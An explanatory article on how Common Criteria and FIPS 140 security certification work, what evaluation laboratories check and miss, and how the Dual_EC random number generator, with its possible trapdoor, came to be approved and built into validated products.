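# Common Criteria and FIPS 140: how government security certification works, and the flawed products it passed

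## What are Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates, and who relies on them?

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are the two certification systems that governments rely on most often when they buy commercial security products. Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating almost any kind of IT product, from firewalls to the chips in passports. FIPS 140 is a US standard that the Canadian government also uses. It covers only cryptographic modules, meaning hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it and manages the keys. In both systems, an accredited laboratory examines the product, a government body reviews the laboratory's work, and the product goes on a public list. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in products on both lists, a few of them possibly deliberate.

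The systems exist because large buyers cannot practically audit the products they buy. An agency that orders a thousand routers cannot take them apart and read their code. Most vendors would refuse to hand the code over, and few agencies employ people who could judge it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's survey of failed evaluations, gives this as the reason agencies rely on certificates. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. How useful the certificate is to the buyer depends on whether the laboratory examined what the buyer cares about, and the rules leave much of that choice to the vendor.

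### How Common Criteria works

The US Department of Defense published the first widely used security evaluation criteria in 1983, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It rated whole computer systems on a single scale from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). Each level specified both the security features a system needed and the strength of the evidence for them. In 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated features from evidence in their ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria). Under ITSEC, the vendor wrote down what the product was supposed to do, and evaluators graded how confident one could be that it did. Those countries then worked with the United States and Canada on the Common Criteria, which became an ISO standard in 1999. The Common Criteria kept the European separation, so a product can earn a high grade even if its vendor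 claims only modest security for it.

An evaluation involves a vendor, a laboratory and a national body called the scheme, which oversees the laboratories and issues the certificates. In the United States, the scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the National Security Agency (NSA). *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), a report by the DoD Office of Inspector General, describes the steps. The vendor picks one of nine approved laboratories, and they decide together which features the laboratory will test. The laboratory tests them, searches for known vulnerabilities and writes a report. NIAP officials check the report and its supporting documents before they certify the product.

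The vendor records its choices about scope in the security target, a document that states what is to be evaluated and what the vendor claims it does. The part of the product chosen for evaluation is called the target of evaluation. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", which evaluators assume works as it should. This might include an office's login server or the operating system under an application. Patel explains that evaluators work only from the security target and examine nothing beyond it.

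Vendors usually base these claims on a protection profile, a published set of requirements for one category of product. There are profiles for operating systems, smart-card chips and virtual private network (VPN) products, which let staff reach an office network over an encrypted connection. According to *CC Statistics 2024*, compiled by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, 323 of the 382 products certified in 2024 followed a profile.

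Part 5 of the current text, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which describe how deeply a product is examined. Each level adds to the evidence required by the one below it. From EAL2 upwards, the laboratory needs the vendor's design documents and test results as well as the product.

| Level | Official name | Main evidence added | Attack potential to resist |
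|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Interface specification and user guidance | Basic, for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, vendor's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design, part of the implementation (such as source code) | Enhanced-basic |
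| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design in a semi-formal notation, modular structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical specification and high-level design | High |

Attack potential, in the last column, is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. EAL4 is probably the highest level a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with a very narrow function. The official list, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), includes data diodes at EAL7. These devices let data cross a network link in one direction only.

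Vendors can also add individual requirements from higher levels, and the list marks these certificates with a plus sign. For example, several Samsung smart-card chips are certified at EAL5+, with the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis added. Evaluators therefore had to consider attackers with high attack potential, whereas plain EAL5 only requires them to consider attackers with moderate potential.

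An EAL indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined the claims in a product's security target, not how secure the product is. Those claims may assume a benign environment. Janovsky and colleagues cite Jonathan Shapiro's analysis of a version of Windows that held an EAL4 certificate. The evaluation assumed a well-managed network with no hostile users, but most copies of Windows don't run under those conditions.

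### Recognition abroad, and two ways of using the standard

A Common Criteria certificate from one country is valid in many others. Governments signed a recognition arrangement in May 2000 (Common Criteria, 2000), and a new one replaced it in 2014, according to the German scheme's page *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* (BSI). The new arrangement had 35 member nations by July 2025. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, including Cyprus, which joined in August 2025 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*).

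Under the worldwide arrangement, members recognize certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a "collaborative" profile, which an international technical group wrote with the members' endorsement. They treat a higher certificate as if it were at the limit, so a foreign chip certified at EAL6 without such a profile counts as EAL2.

The United States has dropped the levels from its own scheme. NIAP instead requires exact conformance, which means that a vendor must claim everything an approved protection profile demands and nothing more. Every product in a category faces the same requirements, so certificates are easier to compare, but the evaluation cannot cover a security feature that the profile has no requirement for. Exact conformance became part of the standard itself in the 2022 revision, whose general part is Common Criteria (2022). The changeover to that revision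 is nearly complete. According to atsec (2024), a briefing from a laboratory company, new evaluations under the previous version may start no later than December 2026. ISO published a new edition of the part on assurance levels, ISO (2026), in April.

European schemes have kept the EAL grades, even as a common scheme, the EUCC, is replacing the national ones in the European Union. The European Commission set up the EUCC by Regulation 2024/482, which prescribes Common Criteria and its companion methodology as the evaluation standards. Certificates are labelled "substantial" or "high" according to how demanding the vulnerability analysis was. The EUCC runs alongside the worldwide arrangement, and the Swedish certification body, CSEC, has set out coexistence procedures for its own scheme. A French certificate for passport software, dated June 2026 and listed in the online database sec-certs,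 has both an EUCC number and a grade of EAL4+.

European certification mostly covers security chips, while North American certification mostly covers network equipment, and the evaluations differ accordingly. In jtsec's count for 2024, all 73 US certificates were based on a profile with no assurance level attached, while 72 of France's 74 were at EAL4 or higher. When a certified chip or a certified firewall fails, the two have therefore usually been through quite different evaluations.

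### FIPS 140 and the cryptography inside a product

Understanding most of the later failures requires a few ideas from cryptography. Encryption protects data from anyone who lacks the key, a secret number, so the key has to be impossible to guess. Devices make keys with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short secret state into a long stream of bits that looks random. The initial state should come from a physical source of noise. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later output, including future keys, while the stream still looks random to everyone else.

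A nonce is a number used once in a protocol, for instance to stop an attacker from replaying an old message. Devices often send nonces unencrypted, so if a device draws its nonces and keys from the same generator, an eavesdropper sees some of the generator's raw output. Some signature algorithms also use a nonce, which must stay secret. A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use or electromagnetic emission. An attacker with good measurements can sometimes recover a key from a chip even when all its calculations are correct.

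FIPS 140 covers the component that performs cryptography, called the module. The vendor first defines the module's boundary by specifying the hardware, software or both inside it, and the validation doesn't apply to anything outside that boundary. The module might be a whole encryption appliance or one of the hundreds of software libraries in a web server.

The vendor also chooses one of four security levels. Level 1 suits software on an ordinary computer and requires no special physical protection. A level 2 module must have seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and operators must log in to a role. A level 3 module identifies each operator individually and erases its keys if someone opens the cover. Level 4 requires protection against intrusion from every side and against deliberate changes of voltage or temperature. The levels differ mostly in physical protection and access control.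 A level 4 module can use the same pseudorandom generator as a level 1 module, so a higher level is not evidence of a better generator.

Testing has two stages, each with its own certificate. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), checks that an implementation of an algorithm computes the right answers. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian government, then validates the module as a whole. At the first stage, a certificate can easily fail to match the product. Patel lists algorithm certificates that cover a library but not the key size the product uses, come from tests on a different processor, or predate the latest patch.

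Every validated module has a public security policy, in which the vendor describes the module and how it handles keys. The policy also lists the approved algorithms and explains how to put the module into its approved mode of operation. This is more than most vendors publish about their cryptography, and it gives outsiders claims to check.

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* dates its approval to March 2019, although validations under FIPS 140-2 stayed active as late as September 2026. FIPS 140-3 contains few requirements of its own and refers instead to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. ISO has since published a 2025 edition, according to atsec.

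### Who has to buy certified products

US rules make both certificates a condition of sale. The main rule for Common Criteria is Policy No. 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems, revised in February 2025. It requires the heads of federal departments and agencies to choose commercial IT products for national security systems from NIAP's list. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, and any that hold classified information. A version of the rule has applied since July 2002. NIAP's brochure for vendors (NIAP, 2023) names customers including the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

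The NSA also approves components for agencies that want to protect classified data with layers of ordinary commercial products. Its *CSfC Components List* makes some requirements compulsory that are optional for the NIAP list.

The FIPS 140 mandate covers more of everyday government. Federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they rely on cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information, and NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. NIAP policy also links the two mandates. Patel notes that it requires a CAVP certificate for each algorithm a vendor claims in a security target, provided NIST tests that algorithm. A firewall vendor that wants to sell to the Pentagon therefore deals with both systems.

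European rules tend to require certification for particular products. For example, EU law requires it for devices that create qualified electronic signatures, which have the legal force of handwritten ones. Many buyers have no obligation to choose certified products, but any organisation may use the public lists as a shortlist. Buyers who do so by choice are perhaps the most likely to read a certificate as a general mark of quality.

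### What the certificate claims, word by word

A Common Criteria certificate, in Patel's formulation, means only that an accredited laboratory examined a particular version of the product, in a particular configuration, against the claims in its security target, using the common methodology, and that a national scheme reviewed the work.

A certificate applies to a particular release of a product in a particular configuration. For example, one US certificate of June 2026 in the sec-certs database covers Juniper's Junos OS 24.2R2 for the EX4400, a network switch. A customer who installs the next release is running software that this evaluation did not cover. Evaluators set the product up by following the vendor's own guide, often with some features switched off, and the certificate's claim no longer applies if an administrator switches them on.

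The security target excludes the most from evaluation, and buyers may not notice. A product that is both a network device and a VPN can be evaluated as only one of the two. NIAP has tried to limit this and, according to atsec, now expects vendors to claim every profile that applies to a product's core functions. But when the DoD Office of Inspector General examined the certification of two products from the software company Ivanti, it found that NIAP officials had not required tests of the core features. NIAP's list did not make clear to buyers which features the laboratory had tested. Vendors can also remove functions from a security target one at a time. Patel describes how they assign functions such as authentication to the operational environment, where the evaluation assumes they are handled. Each of these transfers may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

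The laboratory applies a set method for a limited time, so a certified product may still have vulnerabilities that the method was unlikely to find. The scheme mostly reviews documents, and buyers cannot repeat that review because the detailed evaluation report is not published. They get a shorter certification report and the security target, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page says both must always accompany a certificate. Buyers can find out what the evaluation covered only from these two documents.

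The Common Criteria standard explicitly excludes criteria for the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms and leaves any assessment of their mathematics to the schemes. In the United States, NIST makes that judgement and approves algorithms before any laboratory tests them. A FIPS 140 validation then certifies that a specific version of a module, on the listed platforms and in its approved mode, implements approved algorithms correctly and meets the requirements of its level. The validation process doesn't review NIST's decision to approve an algorithm or check that the product around the module sends all its data through the module. A vendor can therefore build a validated library into a router and still encrypt some of the traffic with other code.

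## What does a testing laboratory check?

Common Criteria laboratories do much of their work by reading the vendor's claims, design documents and test records, and they also run the product and try to break into it. FIPS 140 laboratories run more of their tests on the module itself, but those tests are narrower. The government bodies that review the laboratories' reports generally don't test the product again.

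### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets the minimum work for an evaluation. It divides the work into small tasks called work units and defines the verbs used in them exactly. Evaluators "check" something by making a simple comparison that takes no expertise, and "examine" it by analyzing it with expert judgement. They give each requirement a pass or a fail, and the whole product fails if any requirement does. Evaluators raise problems in observation reports, and the scheme decides whether the vendor may fix a problem and continue the evaluation.

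When a vendor seeks an EAL4 certificate for a firewall, the evaluators begin with the security target, because every later step refers to it. At this stage they examine only that document. They check whether its parts are consistent, for instance whether the listed threats have matching countermeasures, and whether it satisfies any protection profile the vendor claims it meets. They don't assess whether a buyer would have chosen the same claims.

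The vendor also hands over its design documents. The functional specification describes the interfaces through which people or other machines can reach the firewall's security functions. The design breaks the firewall into subsystems and modules, and another document explains how it resists tampering and bypass. Evaluators compare these documents with each other and with the security target. At EAL4 they also trace a sample of the source code back to the design.

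Evaluators also check who can change the source code, how the vendor tracks versions, how the product reaches customers and how secure the offices are. They use written procedures, records, interviews and often a visit to the development site. The methodology includes an example checklist for these visits, with entries such as whether the fence is high and strong enough to stop an easy intrusion and whether staff must log in to read a source file. Evaluators can work from samples, which should be representative, and the vendor should not learn the exact selection in advance. They need smaller samples to show that staff follow a procedure than to show that the product works correctly. A site visit may show that outsiders would struggle to slip code into the firewall, but it provides little evidence about what the authorized developers wrote.

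Evaluators then install the firewall by following the vendor's manuals, which have to lead an administrator to the evaluated configuration. This step tests both the manuals and the running product.

For the functional tests, evaluators start from the vendor's own test plans, expected results and actual results. They only have to "check" that the actual results match the expected ones. They then repeat some of the vendor's tests on the running firewall and add their own. In evaluations against a US protection profile, the profile's supporting documents instead prescribe tests for each requirement, and the evaluators run them all.

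The order of the tests can hide a fault. The methodology's example is a random number generator that needs a starting value. If every test supplies that value first, the tests don't show what happens when the product uses the generator before it has been set. At EAL6 and above, the vendor must justify the order. A clear instruction in the manual may be enough justification, unless an attacker could trigger the generator early, perhaps just by trying to log in.

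After the vulnerability analysis, the laboratory writes an evaluation technical report that gives a verdict and reasons for each requirement. The scheme uses this report to confirm that the laboratory did the work properly. The methodology lets each scheme decide how to do this. A scheme may ask the evaluators to present their findings, or it may redo part of the work itself.

### Vulnerability analysis and the five AVA_VAN grades

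During the vulnerability analysis, evaluators act as attackers. This analysis, labelled AVA_VAN in the standard, has five grades. Each grade sets where evaluators look for weaknesses and how capable an attacker they must assume.

| Grade | Standard level | Where evaluators look | A successful attack fails the product if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Public sources | 9 or less |
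| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Also the guidance and design documents | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Also the source code or equivalent, in a search focused on areas of concern | 13 or less |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | All the design evidence, by a method planned in advance | 19 or less |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | The same | 24 or less |

At every grade, evaluators list possible weaknesses and test the plausible ones on the product. The last column shows the attack potential, a score that evaluators calculate by adding up points for five factors. A higher score means a harder attack. Scores of 0 to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High.

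The methodology includes a worked example of an attack on a terminal where users log in with a four- to six-digit number. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects runs such as 7654. If a user picks four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible numbers. Removing the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average, the attacker needs about 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

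The table scores this attack and a hypothetical one on a smart card. In the hypothetical attack, an expert takes three weeks to work out how to recover a key from the card's power use. The attack needs measuring equipment, a design document that the vendor shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and a few hours with the victim's card.

| Factor | Points available | Guessing the login number | Attack on the smart card |
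|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | Within a week: 1 | Within a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
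| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **18** |

The login number fails at every grade. The smart card passes at AVA_VAN.3, where only attacks of 13 points or fewer count against it, but fails at AVA_VAN.4.

A small change in circumstances can move a product across these lines. If the card's vendor had confined the design document to a few of its own teams, the attacker's knowledge would count as sensitive. The total would rise to 22, and the card would pass at AVA_VAN.4. If someone instead posted the design details and a working script online, a proficient person could repeat the attack in a day with the same equipment, and the total would fall to 8. The score therefore estimates the effort and resources an attack requires at the time of the evaluation. According to Common Criteria, the values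 have no mathematical proof behind them, and schemes may adjust them for particular technologies.

An attack that scores above the level the product must resist doesn't block the certificate. Evaluators record it in their confidential report as a "residual vulnerability". FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency that runs the country's certification scheme, asks only for residual vulnerabilities in the next category up. At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators therefore report Enhanced-Basic attacks and don't consider harder ones.

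### What a search against a "basic" attacker leaves out

Patel explains that for evaluations against protection profiles, the laboratory usually only has to search public sources for known weaknesses that might apply to the product and test whatever the search suggests. It tests against a basic attacker, meaning one with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Buyers who hear that a product passed a vulnerability analysis may expect much more, such as weeks of work by skilled attackers. Products used for military or intelligence work probably attract better-equipped attackers.

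A search of public sources mainly finds flaws that are already published. Evaluators may discover a new one during other work, but no work unit requires them to. At the two lowest grades, the methodology does not even expect evaluators to know particular conference papers or university theses, although many attacks on cryptographic hardware first appear in such work.

The search also depends on knowing what is inside the product. If a firewall contains an old copy of an encryption library and nobody tells the evaluators, they have no reason to look up that library's flaws. The 2022 edition of the standard partly addresses this by requiring a list of third-party components, but only from AVA_VAN.2 upwards.

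Evaluators may disregard a weakness if the operational environment would prevent attackers from exploiting it, as a locked server room might prevent tampering. Under the methodology, the vulnerability analysis at every grade also excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm.

The methodology mentions backdoors and describes two main ways to find them. Evaluators may find an undocumented interface by chance during testing. They can also run the product in a debugger while they exercise each documented interface, note which code never runs, and read that code. This could expose a secret login routine, but it would be much less likely to expose a weakness in code that runs every time the product makes a key.

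According to Patel, a shallow search still reliably catches known flaws in components that the vendor has disclosed, and certified products have publicly failed to meet even that standard.

### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Patel's survey is a rare first-hand account of this work. Patel evaluated network and server products at one accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the survey combines that experience with the standards, public certification documents and earlier research. It describes nine classes of failure, numbered E1 to E9. To be included, a type of failure had to recur across vendors, show up at an identifiable work unit, and be something a vendor could have acted to prevent.

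| Class | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| E1: Security target | The boundary is too broad, too narrow or emptied by assumptions | Delay, or a certificate that omits important functions |
| E2: Profile conformance | The product lacks something the profile requires | Delay while the vendor changes the product or the claim |
| E3: Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target | Testing stops and the vendor amends the claim |
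| E4: Evidence | Documents or test records cannot support a verdict | Rework |
| E5: Cryptography | Algorithm certificates, entropy data or proof of key destruction are missing | Long waits for suppliers |
| E6: Functional tests | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | Uneven assurance that buyers cannot see |
| E7: Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Flaws surface after certification |
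| E8: Guidance | The manuals don't lead to the evaluated configuration | Delay, and customers who run something else |
| E9: Drift | The product or its settings change after certification | The certificate no longer describes what customers run |

Many of these failures delay a certificate or force the vendor to correct a claim, so they are signs that the evaluation is working. Patel's example for E3 is a security target that lists twelve cipher suites, the sets of algorithms that two devices can agree to use for an encrypted connection. The evaluator tries each suite while watching the network traffic and finds that the device supports only nine. Vendors rarely intend this kind of mismatch. Someone may have copied the list from an earlier product, or following the instructions for the secure configuration may switch off a feature that the security target claims. In another example, a device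 accepts a deliberately broken certificate chain that it should reject.

The failures in E6 are more worrying because the product passes and the gap stays hidden. A device can act as a server, which receives connections, or as a client, which starts them. Servers are fairly easy to test because the evaluator's computer starts each connection and controls every detail. To test a client, the evaluator has to get the device to connect outwards with settings the evaluator chooses, and many products offer no convenient way to do that. Evaluators sometimes copied their test tools onto the device and ran them there. As a result, clients tend to be tested less thoroughly, but the certificate records the same pass for both roles.

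Some tests need a failure that nobody can cause from outside the device. For example, a profile may require the device to notice when its source of randomness breaks down. To test this, evaluators may need the vendor to supply a build with a way to trigger the fault. If that build responds correctly, they infer that the product on sale would do the same.

The prescribed tests also cover one feature at a time. For example, no test checks what happens when a device resumes an old encrypted session after someone has revoked the certificate used to set it up. Patel points out that such combinations are too specific for the individual tests and beyond the scope of the vulnerability search.

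An evaluator can have trouble proving that a product correctly refused access. If the evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows some encrypted data and then a disconnection, but not why the device disconnected. A reviewer at the certification scheme therefore has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

From the first day, evaluators find steps missing or out of order in the setup guidance, and they sometimes have to reset the device to its factory state and start again. Some settings also disappear when the device restarts, so an administrator who doesn't notice could end up outside the evaluated configuration without changing anything.

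Patel traces seven of the nine classes to decisions vendors make, often years before the evaluation. The other two, E7 and E9, come from the design of the certification system, which limits the search for flaws and certifies one specific version of a product.

The survey reflects one evaluator's work at one laboratory under one scheme, and it does not estimate how often each failure occurs. Confidentiality rules prevented Patel from describing any client's product, so the example of twelve and nine cipher suites illustrates a type of failure rather than a particular case. The accounts of E3, E4, E6 and E8 depend most on personal experience and are the hardest for outsiders to verify. Vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from Patel's own work, although the published methodology supports the main points about it.

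### A FIPS 140 validation and its known-answer tests

A FIPS 140 validation usually starts with tests of the algorithms. Suppose the firewall's vendor wants to validate its encryption library. The laboratory downloads a set of inputs from a NIST server, the Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System. The library processes them, the laboratory returns the outputs, and the server compares these with the correct answers. NIST says it set up the algorithm testing programme with the Canadian government in July 1995. It later designed the server's protocol to standardise how participants generate, submit and validate test evidence.

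A toy pseudorandom generator shows how known-answer tests work. Its secret state is a number from 0 to 15. To produce an output, it multiplies the state by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder after dividing by 16. The result is both the output and the next state.

If the test supplies a starting state of 7, the first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next two outputs are 1 and 8, so the laboratory expects 6, 1, 8. If a programmer had subtracted 3 instead of adding it, the first output would be 0 and the test would catch the mistake.

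Several serious faults would still pass:

- The vendor starts every device it sells from state 7. The test supplies its own starting state, so it never reveals where the product gets one.
- The product contains this generator but makes its keys with some other code. The test only shows that the generator works when something calls it.
- Whoever chose the numbers 5 and 3 knows a secret way to predict the outputs. A match with the expected answers confirms that the product uses exactly those numbers.

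A real algorithm has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the test can also miss a bug that appears only for rare inputs. The server reduces that risk by testing many inputs. It cannot catch the three faults above, because it doesn't check the vendor's choice of algorithm or whether the product uses it properly.

Each test covers a limited piece of the cryptography. Many algorithms use simpler ones as building blocks, and NIST requires separate tests for those. The list of available tests changes. In April 2026, NIST (2026) added tests for key agreement on two widely used elliptic curves, Curve25519 and Curve448, to its demonstration server. Where no test exists, NIST has sometimes accepted the vendor's own statement that its code follows the standard. Once a test becomes available, NIST sets a date after which submissions must include it. NIST put tests for the current digital signature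 standard on the production server in February 2023 and made them compulsory for submissions after 25 July that year.

### Module tests and source review

The laboratory then tests the module as a whole. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, lists, for each requirement, the evidence the vendor must supply and the procedure the tester must follow. Testers try the module's functions in different user roles and confirm that it stops working after a failed self-test. Some of these self-tests are known-answer tests, with the same limits as the ones the laboratory runs. For hardware at the higher levels, testers also try to open the case and check what happens to the seals and the keys.

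FIPS 140 laboratories review source code even for level 1 modules, whereas Common Criteria evaluators need it only at EAL4 and above. The FIPS laboratories check that the code matches the vendor's design and the security policy, for instance in how it erases keys. A careful reviewer may notice other problems, but FIPS 140 has no close counterpart to Common Criteria's AVA_VAN analysis, in which evaluators have to think up attacks and try them.

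### Entropy assessment

Algorithm tests cannot show whether a random number generator's starting state is unpredictable, so NIST has a separate standard for that, SP 800-90B. It measures unpredictability as min-entropy, which depends on how likely an attacker's best guess is to be right. If the most likely output of a noise source has probability *p*, each output contains −log₂ *p* bits of min-entropy. A fair coin toss gives one bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time gives only about 0.415 bits, so a device using the biased coin would need at least 617 tosses to collect 256 bits.

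The laboratory collects raw data from the noise source, before any processing can hide its flaws. *Entropy Source Validation Testing*, a page by the testing company atsec, describes two sets of a million samples each. The first comes from a continuous run, and the second from restarting the source 1,000 times and taking 1,000 samples after each restart. The restarts can reveal a source that starts in much the same way every time. Small devices often cannot store this much data. Patel describes scripts that moved it off the device in pieces.

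Statistical tests alone cannot show that a noise source is truly random. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks random to anyone who lacks its starting state, so a source that secretly contained one could pass. The vendor therefore also has to explain where the randomness physically comes from, why its entropy estimate is reasonable and how the device would detect a failure. According to NIST's *Entropy Validation Server*, the laboratory submits all this information to an automated server, which runs the statistical tool, and a CMVP reviewer then judges the written explanation. The vendor may find that explanation hard to write because the noise source is often inside another company's chip.

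Entropy sources have had their own certificates since April 2022, and several modules can share a certificate. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E79*, for example, is for a Quantum Xchange source that uses no dedicated noise hardware. It credits each 256-bit output with full entropy, but only on one version of the Debian operating system and one Intel processor, so it doesn't cover the same software on a different processor.

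The entropy programme was still growing in 2026. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists certificate E368, for a Samsung generator, dated 28 October. NIST (2016) says on a programme page updated in May that the CMVP also accepts complete random bit generators for validation, under another standard, SP 800-90C. Validating the complete generator covers the path from the noise source to the generator's output, which separate tests of the two parts can miss. However, Moore and Celi note in a presentation on the programme that some requirements of SP 800-90B may fall outside validation testing.

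### Review by the CMVP

The laboratory sends its test report and the module's security policy to the CMVP, whose reviewers ask it about anything unclear or inconsistent. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the CMVP's task as validating third-party assertions that a module meets FIPS 140-3. The reviewers therefore depend heavily on what the laboratory observed and recorded.

NIST says that vendors, laboratories and validation authorities can't keep up with the pace of innovation. It is developing an automated system in which laboratories would submit evidence in a structured form, and took comments on a draft until June 2026. The system should make reviews faster and more consistent, but it would not by itself add tests for faults that the current tests miss.

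### How far are these schemes "process-based"?

A Common Criteria evaluation is partly a check on paperwork and procedures, as critics sometimes say of security certification, but it also examines the product itself. Evaluators examine the vendor's process through a site visit and reviews of version control and delivery. They assess the security target, design documents and manuals, which describe the product, mostly by reading them. They examine the product directly through source review, functional tests and penetration tests.

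How closely a laboratory examines the vendor's process depends on the type of evaluation. In a European smart-card evaluation at EAL5 or above, it examines both the process and the code in detail. Under US protection profiles, it typically checks little about the process beyond clear version labels, and concentrates on prescribed tests of the running product.

FIPS 140 is more product-based than either. The algorithm tests run the vendor's code, the entropy samples come from the product's noise source, and testers handle the hardware itself. Vendors must also document their version control and development tools, but this is a small part of the work.

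## How did Dual_EC, a generator that can hold a trapdoor, get into validated products?

Dual_EC got into validated products because NIST had approved it, and FIPS 140 laboratories don't review NIST's choice of algorithms. Whoever chose Dual_EC's constants could know a secret way to predict its output, which is the last of the three faults in the toy generator above. The NSA supplied the algorithm and the constants. NIST published them in June 2006 in a standard called SP 800-90, which made Dual_EC one of four approved pseudorandom generators. By then, cryptographers had pointed out the possible trapdoor and a second flaw. Vendors built the generator into their products anyway, partly because they wanted certificates.

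### How the trapdoor works

Dual_EC is short for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator. An elliptic curve here is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the multiple sP. A computer can compute sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

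The usual version of Dual_EC uses a curve called P-256. Its state s is a secret 256-bit number, and the standard prints two points, P and Q, for everyone to use. Each step consists of two calculations, where x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point:

- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

Suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. The attacker sees one output, which is the x-coordinate of sQ. The curve's equation supplies the y-coordinate, so the attacker now has the whole point sQ and can multiply it by d:

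d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The equation allows two values of y, but both lead to the same state. With that state, the attacker can predict all later output.

Shumow and Ferguson noted in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* (2007) that some such d exists for any choice of P and Q, because the curve has a prime number of points. The danger depends on whether anyone knows d. Finding it from P and Q alone would require solving the problem whose difficulty all elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. But whoever picks the points can take the curve's usual base point as P, choose d in secret, and use the two to compute a Q that looks like any other point.

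Powers modulo 23 follow the same pattern with numbers small enough to check by hand. Instead of multiplying a point by s, the generator raises a number to the power s and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The designer picks Q = 5 and the secret d = 3, then publishes P = 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. A device is in state 18.

| | The device | An attacker who knows d = 3 |
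|---|---|---|
| First output | 5^18 leaves 6, which the device sends as a nonce | Sees 6 |
| Next state | 10^18 leaves 9, which stays secret | Computes 6³ = 216, which leaves 9 |
| Next output | 5^9 leaves 11, which becomes a key | Computes 5^9, which leaves 11 |

Cubing the nonce works because (5^18)³ equals (5³)^18, which is 10^18. Anyone could find d in this small example by trying 1, 2 and 3, but the same search is infeasible on P-256.

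The real generator drops the top 16 bits of the x-coordinate and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes. The attacker has to guess the missing bits, which have only 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. About half of those values don't correspond to a point on the curve, according to Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, so roughly 2^15 remain. The attacker multiplies the point for each remaining value by d, computes the next output and compares it with what the device sent. Two more bytes of output usually narrow the list to one or two candidates. In December 2013, Aris Adamantiadis published a program that does this. It took 18.5 seconds on a single processor core, and Checkoway and colleagues wrote a version that took 3.7.

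Each extra bit the generator dropped would have doubled the attacker's work, and dropping half of the x-coordinate would have made the trapdoor useless in practice.

### From a banking committee to SP 800-90

SP 800-90 grew out of a banking standard. X9, the American standards committee for financial services, started a project on random number generation around 1998 and made little progress for several years. The project eventually became mainly the work of NIST and the NSA, according to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides by John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote SP 800-90. NIST developed its own document in parallel, with nearly the same text. Kelsey confirms in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that the NSA provided Dual_EC.

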